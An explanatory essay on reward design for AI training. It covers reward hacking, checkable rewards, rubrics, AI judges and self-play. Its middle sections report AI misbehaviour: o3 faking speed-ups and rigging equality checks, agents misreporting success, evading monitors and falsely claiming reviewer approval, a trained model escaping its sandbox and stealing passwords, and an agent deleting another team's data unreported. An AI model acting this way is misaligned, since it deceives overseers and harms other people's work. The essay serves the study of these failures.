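### Sudden failures in programmed rewards

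*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests nine flawed rewards, all written as programs, in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Each had a separate true reward for comparison. The researchers made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks, and in some cases by training them for longer or giving them finer control or better information. With five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden.

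In one simulation, cars merged onto a busy road. The true goal included short journeys, but the programmed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop the cars under their control on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If it stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

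The program measured average speed perfectly, so collecting more data on speed would not have helped. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward might have given a warning in this case, because it was negative. But in the other cases the researchers checked, the correlation was positive, and some agents still exploited the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

Greater capability is not always harmful. In the Atari game, one reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting, and larger networks also did better on the true score because they flew further, although a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. But a designer who has tested only weak agents cannot assume that strong ones will behave the same way. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector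 they describe did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The results with reward models seem to differ from those in the simulations. When Gao and colleagues increased the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they compared only two sizes, whereas the networks in the simulations varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

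### Coding agents that pass the tests

A coding agent has more ways to exploit its reward than a simulated car, because it can often read or change the program that scores it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 did this when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked it to write a faster version of a calculation. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that instead of calculating it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the running time. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that its answer always counted as matching the correct one.

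The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one task in the second set, it cheated in every run. The second set was also harder, so seeing the scoring function may not be the only cause of the difference.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of the cheating. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on the calculation task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions against cheating did not reduce how often o3 planned to cheat. It did so in 80 per cent of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when instructed not to cheat, and 95 per cent when instructed to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

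o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests because they were not part of its training. METR infers that it had learned to cheat in similar training tasks. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarises, supports this inference. The experiment created conflicts between what people had asked for and what the grader would reward, and o3 increasingly chose what would be rewarded as its training progressed.

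An agent must also be able to find a flaw before training can reinforce exploiting it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for flaws. The pattern is less clear among stronger models. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had one company's models as an exception. Rogero also cites a third in which more capable models cheated less. More capable models can cheat in new ways, but developers can also train them not to.

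Coding agents misbehave in ordinary work too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions, found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, it deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research much more often. Training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

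The result does not hold for every model. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both learned to cheat. In one environment, GPT-OSS replaced the program that launched the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But both models' scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training.

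One difference is that Anthropic first trained its model on documents describing the hacks, whereas these two models discovered them on their own. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They also acknowledge their training may have been too weak. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models, it did find some wider misbehaviour, but not consistently.

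The most serious results come from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It had never made such attacks before this training. The trained model also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so.

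Yet the model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader and misbehaving would not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sabotage of research, although Anthropic's earlier experiment had. How far cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and its training. A developer who tests a model only in conversations without a score could miss the problem.

### Current cheating rates

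In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most did not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a cheating benchmark that covers 20 models and a wider range of work. The table shows five of the benchmark's results.

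| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The test therefore counts overstepping a boundary as well as fooling a scorer.

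The rates can't be used to compare kinds of reward, because developers train a model on a mixture of programmed and learned rewards, and the models also differ in size, data and safety training. But the low rates at the top of the table do show that a model can be capable without cheating often.

### Remedies for learned rewards

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimising a learned reward. But Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty earned no more true reward than one trained without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In the illustration above, holding the policy at d = 20 keeps the full gain of 5.0, while holding it at d = 5 gives up 40 per cent of it. Developers without a gold model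 do not know where the peak is, so they have to guess how strong to make the penalty.

A cautious developer can train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and use the lowest of their scores as the reward. Suppose three models all give an ordinary reply 2 points, but give a strange one 5, 1 and 0. Both replies average 2, but the strange one's lowest score is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. The method fails if all the models overrate the same reply, which is likely when they learned from the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles helped, including one from 2023 in which, according to its title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

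Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people then judge the new behaviour that training has produced. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides the training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each, the true reward rises by β × d × log k. In the illustration, four stages of about 5 units each add 3.0 to the true reward, for a total of 12.0, compared with 5.0 for a single stage of 20. This gain is predicted, not measured. The prediction assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the first, and it cannot hold if the stages keep getting shorter. But it fits the results on Pong, where an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to play endless rallies. Fresh labels cannot help if the raters misjudge the new behaviour.

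A newer method, gradient regularisation, steers the agent away from fragile high scores. The gradient measures how sharply the score changes when training slightly adjusts the policy's network. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the objective to

average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

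where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that errors in a reward often form narrow peaks. A wrong answer may score well only with one particular layout, for instance, whereas a good answer remains good after small changes.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with language models, the method did better than a KL penalty. When the reward came from a learned model, GPT preferred the method's replies more often. The method also kept the policy from concentrating on the format of its answers when the reward was programmed for mathematics, and from exploiting the judge's errors when the judge was an AI. Some of these experiments used very small models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the policy and 1.5 billion for the judge. Ackermann and colleagues note that they have not shown whether the method protects against broad errors. For example, a reward model that favours every long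 answer might have no narrow peak to avoid.

### Remedies for programmed rewards

A KL penalty cannot correct for a checking program that accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model starts out giving the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the program accepts only these two. Both earn the same reward, so the best policy under the KL penalty raises their probabilities by the same factor. With a weak penalty, the model ends up giving the right answer about 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one about 20 per cent, so one accepted answer in five is wrong, the same share as before training.

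Real training can do better or worse than this, because learning from one question also changes the answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a tiny network learned 64 multiplications from a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each, as well as the right one. At the start, about 13 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each question, the share fell to 2.5 per cent, because training on the other questions penalised that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every question, the share averaged 16 per cent, though it varied widely between runs.

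Li and colleagues compared two ways of patching the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. In this toy setting, removing wrong answers that the model repeated across questions mattered more than reducing the total number of errors. When designing tests for coding agents, a trick that gets past any test suite may therefore deserve attention before a flaw in one test.

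Rogero reports general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce cheating, but also that agents often look for another way to cheat. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands for fetching code from GitHub, the agents tried others. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

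Developers can also use another model to detect cheating and penalise it during training. METR warns that this rewards cheating that the detector misses, and recommends using the detector to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. This is meant to stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour, because the model is no longer disobeying anyone when it cheats. Rogero says this worked better than ordinary human-feedback training in Anthropic's experiment, but that later work found gaps in it.

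### Which kind of reward is harder to hack?

None of these experiments gave the same agent the same task with both a learned and a programmed reward, so judging which is easier to hack is partly a matter of opinion. A programmed reward seems harder to hack when it checks the whole goal and the agent cannot alter the checker or find the answers elsewhere. AlphaZero could train on the results of chess games indefinitely because winning was the goal and the rules allowed no other way to earn the reward. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons would eventually have become an unreliable measure of good play, even if AlphaZero could not have altered it.

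If the program checks only part of the goal, a learned reward may be safer, provided that training is brief and people can judge the results. The reward model's errors build up gradually in the gold-model experiments, so a developer who regularly collects fresh judgements has a chance to stop in time. A gap in a program can go unused until an agent is capable enough to find it, and then the agent gets full reward for exploiting it. The clearest example is a coding agent that can edit its own tests, where I would trust a reviewer who reads the code more than a programmed reward.

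## Rewards for language models: checkable answers, rubrics and AI judges

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code, so training needs no raters or reward model. But a program can't check most of what people ask language models to do. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56 per cent of use is open-ended, such as requests for stories, advice and explanations. For these tasks, developers increasingly have a second language model judge the answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

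### Credit within a group

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then credits each answer according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

credit = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these credits. A correct answer gets more credit when fewer answers are correct, so if only 1 of the 8 is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Some older algorithms train a separate network to predict how well the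 model will do on each problem, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

If all 8 answers are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, every credit is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time produces at least one correct answer in only 7.7 per cent of its groups of 8. A model that solves it 95 per cent of the time gets all 8 right in 66 per cent of groups. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful for training.

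The credit also applies to the whole answer, so a model that reaches the right result by bad reasoning gets as much as one that reasons well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one remedy, adding criteria that penalise faulty steps.

Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their review that RLVR and RLHF pose different statistical problems. In RLHF the reward is hidden, so developers have to estimate it from noisy judgements that vary from person to person. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one reply to another, it takes about 100 judgements to distinguish that majority from an even split with reasonable confidence. In RLVR a single check usually settles whether an answer is right, but right answers may be rare. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate 1,000 answers, on average, to produce one that can be reinforced. Liu,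 Shi and Sun regard the two methods as complementary, because a check for correctness does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

The best-known demonstration of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned to continue text, and skipped the usual stage of training on examples of good answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, the reward consisted only of rules. One rule checked the answer by comparing it with the solution or running the code, and another checked that the reasoning was in the required format. The model learned to reason through problems without training on reasoning that people had written for the purpose. The method still relied on human-written text, which made up much of the base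 model's training data, and on problems with known answers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages, using more human data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style closer to how people think. They then applied RLVR, with an extra reward for using one language consistently. Next, they had the model write many answers, kept the best and mixed them with other material, including writing tasks. The resulting set had about 800,000 examples, according to the survey. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models fitted to preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

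According to the survey, the early rounds relied on rules alone to protect the model's fragile reasoning skills, and preference rewards became practical only once those skills were established. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that rules can teach reasoning, but not that they can produce a finished assistant, and DeepSeek did not use them that way.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

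Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the RLVR methods of the time made models more reliable at what they could already do rather than teaching them something new. They found that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Trained models were more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but when each model had many attempts at a problem, the base models often solved a wider range of problems.

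To see how both can be true, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

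Yue and colleagues found that six popular RLVR algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

GRPO can only give credit to answers that the model writes, which may explain why RLVR might have this limit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, if the chance of a correct answer starts at exactly zero, it stays there. Real language models give almost every possible answer some probability, so in practice the limit depends on how long training takes. In the same simplified model, with a perfect checker, a problem with a 0.01 per cent chance of a correct answer at the start takes about ten times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 1 per cent. This assumes groups large enough to contain some correct answers. If the model succeeds 0.01 per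 cent of the time and each group has 8 answers, fewer than one group in 1,000 would contain a correct one.

The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to nine in ten, users can do something they could not do before, even though the base model would eventually have found the answer. Rad's model also treats each problem separately, whereas in real training, practice on one problem changes how the model handles others. A model that masters easier problems first may start to get some harder ones right, which gives GRPO correct answers to reinforce. Training in this order is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue's question by arguing that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues' conclusion is consistent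 with this, since they say that current methods have not realized the full potential of reinforcement learning.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make two kinds of mistake: they reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Rad and colleagues combine the two in one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts answers at random has J = 0. In their model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

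−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if J is negative, they take over. Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. When half the answers are wrong, the model learns at about 61 per cent of the speed it would with a perfect checker, but it ends up in the same place.

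A checker that rejects some right answers slows learning most late in training. Ten times as much training eventually cuts the share of wrong answers by a factor of 100 if the checker is perfect, but only by a factor of 10 if it rejects some right answers.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

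When J is zero, the formula predicts no improvement. Yet Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model often worked through problems in code, and training made it do so more often even when the rewards were random. So an improvement after RLVR does not prove that the model learned from the rewards. Researchers need to compare the result with that of training the same model on random rewards or another reward, and preferably repeat the test on more than one model family.

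The formula also assumes that the checker's error rates apply equally to all wrong answers. If the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, training can make that answer more common, and the overall error rate can rise.

A checker can therefore do well in a test and still ruin training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of problems. One set had mostly numerical answers. The other had equations, matrices and similar expressions as answers, which can take many equivalent forms. The table shows the model's average score on a range of mathematics and science tests, which was 13.3 before training.

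| Checker | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small language model trained as a checker | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general language model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker hardly mattered when the answers were numbers. When they were complex expressions, the small checker left the model worse than before training. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell from 12.5 to 0.4.

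But the small checker had agreed with human labels in 83 per cent of 168 difficult cases and accepted 93 per cent of the right answers among them. Its J on those cases was far above zero, so Rad's formula would have predicted slower learning rather than collapse. The model probably found wrong answers that were not in the test and that the checker accepted, though Aggarwal and colleagues do not establish this. They conclude that even slight imperfections in a checker can do serious damage.

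### Turning a rubric into a reward

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the earliest well-known use of AI judges. It kept the structure of RLHF but replaced the raters' choices with those of a language model, which compares pairs of replies according to written principles. Liu, Shi and Sun report that later studies found AI feedback could match human feedback for summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost, but that any bias in the judge passes into the training. In newer methods, the judge scores each answer while the model trains.

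Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, do this with a separate rubric for every question. First, a strong language model reads the question and a reference answer, and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then writes 16 answers, and a judge (another language model) decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

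reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

where "met" is 1 or 0. GRPO then compares the 16 rewards as it would for mathematics problems.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of amount) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Answer A includes the working and a warning about the risks, but recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working.

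| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Calculates 780 mEq, then lowers it for safety | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the main test result | 0.3 | yes | no |
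| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward. Each criterion is reasonable, but adding up the scores lets good working make up for the wrong dose. A developer could avoid this by rewarding only answers that meet every essential criterion, but fewer answers would then earn a reward.

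Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. The next table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did on 1,000 health conversations after different kinds of training. The rubric rows use the single-score method.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer alone | 23.9% |
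| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement. A rubric written without a reference answer did no better than giving the judge the reference alone, and combining the two worked best. The test grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, which favours models trained on rubrics. Rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, which has an answer key, by up to 7 per cent relative to a judge without rubrics. The study did not include a reward model trained on human preferences, so it cannot show whether rubrics beat RLHF.

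Some details of the rubric mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

### One verdict or a checklist?

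The effect of a judge's errors is hard to measure when nobody knows the right verdict. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) therefore studied instructions that a program could also check. In one example, an answer has to contain three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that does only two of these gets a reward of 2/3. One language model wrote the checklists and another judged each item, while the researchers kept the program's verdicts for comparison.

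Command R7B started at 73.9 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Training with a 20-billion-parameter AI judge raised its score to 84.2 per cent, and a 120-billion-parameter judge raised it to 85.0 per cent. Training on the program's verdicts raised it to 88.9 per cent, so the AI judges achieved roughly 70 to 75 per cent of that gain.

A checklist makes a noisy judge more useful. When the smaller judge gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 48 per cent of right answers and 34 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.14. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87 per cent of the requirements that were met and 28 per cent of those that were not, for a J of 0.59. Averaging the verdicts on separate items also reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average over K items is at most 1/(4K), so using six items lowers the maximum from 1/4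 to 1/24. But a judge that misinterprets an answer may get several items wrong together, which makes averaging less effective.

Part of the difference in J may come from requirements the program doesn't check. Asked for two science fiction books, a model might list *1984* and *Brave New World*. The program only counts the titles. A judge might reject them as political fiction, and the comparison would record this as the judge's mistake. The checklist's advantage after training was also smaller than the difference in J might suggest. With the smaller judge, the checklist scored 84.2 per cent against 80.8 for single verdicts, but with the larger judge, single verdicts did slightly better (85.6 against 85.0).

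The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1 per cent with checklists written by the model being trained, 82.4 with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the true list of requirements. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, switching to the larger judge raised the score only from 82.4 to 84.0.

Dash and colleagues also had the model judge its own answers during training, and its score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 steps. Because one network did both jobs, training could increase the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the answers. The researchers limited this by training the judge on labelled examples, taking several votes on each item and penalising approval of items in failed answers. The best version reached 77.0 per cent, far below the score with a separate judge.

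### Comparisons with preference-trained reward models

Aggarwal and colleagues compared the main kinds of reward more directly. They trained the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers a program can easily check, and separately on 3,000 whose answers are hard to check. The reward came from a reward model fitted to preferences, a rule-based checker, or an AI judge that reasons before giving a score. The table shows average scores on five sets of competition problems. The model scored 35.2 before this training.

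| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained reward model (Skywork) | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| AI judge without reference answers | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| AI judge with reference answers | 40.9 | 43.2 |

RLVR beat the reward model when the program could recognise right answers, but had no advantage otherwise. The AI judge did best in both cases. Two other reward models scored 29.8 and 36.1 on the hard-to-check problems, and the first made the model worse than it had been before training.

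However, the judge was larger than the Skywork reward model, with 32 billion parameters to its 8 billion. The researchers had also trained the judge on 18,774 answers from the model it would judge, using verdicts from a still larger language model. Without that training, the same judge led to a score of 41.9 instead of 43.4. Training it on answers from other models didn't help (the scores were 41.1 and 40.4), so a judge seems to need training on answers from the model it will judge.

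Size did not fully explain the results, since an untrained judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to a score of 38.8, better than any of the three larger reward models on the same problems. Reasoning about an answer before scoring it therefore seems to help, at least in mathematics. The experiment does not show that AI feedback contains better information than human feedback, because nobody collected new human judgements of these answers.

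For open-ended requests, the results were closer. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using the model itself as a judge to compare pairs of answers. For the version that reasons before it replies, this raised the win rate on difficult prompts from 6.4 to 8.5 per cent, while training with the two reward models lowered it to 6.0 and 4.3 per cent. On creative writing, one of the reward models did best, with 15.8 per cent, but its lead over the AI judge, at 14.7, was within the margin of error. The other reward model reached 8.4 per cent. AI judges also picked the winners in these tests, which could favour models trained with an AI judge.

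### Judging stories

Writing is a harder test for rubrics because a story can satisfy a list of criteria and still be dull. Motwani and colleagues used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The model's reward rose steadily, almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

Their alternative relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. They first had the model write several stories and pick its favourite, and confirmed that the stronger model GPT-5.2 rated this choice above a typical attempt. They then used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge. For each criterion, it compares every story in a group with every other, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion, which gets half the total weight, and the earlier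 ones share the other half.

Suppose eight stories are compared on four criteria. One story wins 6 of its 7 comparisons on the newest criterion, and 4, 3 and 2 on the others. Its reward is 1/2 × 6/7 + 1/6 × (4/7 + 3/7 + 2/7), or 0.64. Comparisons also remove one of the problems that Dash and colleagues found, that a judge can raise the average reward by approving of everything. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average is always one half.

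The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it beat the original model in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, while the model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5 per cent. Human evaluators, whose preferences are better evidence than another AI judge's opinion, also preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On a second writing benchmark, which scores each story separately, the two training methods were almost equal (80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0), so the size of the advantage depends on the test.

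Motwani and colleagues varied both the pairwise judging and the gradual introduction of criteria, so their comparison does not show how much each contributed. Both methods compared used AI feedback, so the comparison also did not test whether a reward model fitted to readers' choices would have done as well.

### What people still have to decide

Training with AI judges needs fewer human judgements, but people still have to decide what the judges should look for. Dash and colleagues classify "Is the response engaging?" as a spurious criterion for a prompt about Paris because the prompt did not ask for it, though it might be the most important criterion for a short story. A language model can propose a list of criteria with or without engagement, and a high reward would not show which list readers wanted.

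People need not write every rubric. In the health experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people. Experts had written some of those reference answers. When the same model wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, the score fell from 35.9 to 32.4 per cent. In fields such as medicine, experts may therefore use their time better by writing or correcting reference answers than by comparing thousands of replies. This is harder in open research, where a reference answer may not exist yet.

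Someone also has to test the AI judge. Aggarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to grade the harder answers in their experiments. They first checked it against human labels in the 168 cases where it had disagreed with the rule-based program, and o3 was right in 94 per cent of them. This is good evidence that o3 was more accurate than the program, but the sample contains no cases in which both made the same mistake. To find those, people would have to check answers on which the two agreed, including answers that the model wrote late in its training.

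## How self-play trains an agent without people, and where it works

In self-play, an agent practises against a copy or a past version of itself. In a board game the rules determine who won, so the agent can play millions of games without a person judging them or checking an AI judge's verdicts.

The copy is also about as strong as the agent, which matters because a player learns little from the results if it always wins or always loses. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, uses a rating scale on which a player 200 points weaker than its opponent wins about a quarter of their games, and a player 2,000 points weaker wins about one in 100,000. A beginner that practised only against a champion would almost never have a win to learn from. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and the copy improves as the beginner does.

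### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program and the forerunner of AlphaZero, has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, at every step choosing the move with the highest value of

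Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times simulations have tried it, and c is a constant. The total visits are the sum of N over the moves in that position. Suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10, so it scores 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average result of 0.05, but it scores 0.22, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps getting good results, later simulations return to it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, or the rules determine it if the game is over.

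The visit counts then become new move probabilities. If B ends up with 1,120 of the 1,600 visits, its probability rises from 10 to 70 per cent. Training adjusts the network so that next time it gives B something closer to 70 per cent before any search. Once the game has ended, training also moves the network's estimates towards the actual result. Leaving out a small penalty on large network weights, the loss for each position is

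loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the network's estimate, and π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities of move a after and before the search. An estimate of 0.4 adds 0.36 to the loss if the player wins and 1.96 if the player loses.

The better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better moves to learn from. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, points out that a game gives feedback on many moves but only one signal about who won. That signal is still essential because it ties the whole process to the rules. Late in a game, simulations reach finished positions, and accurate estimates there gradually improve the estimates for earlier positions.

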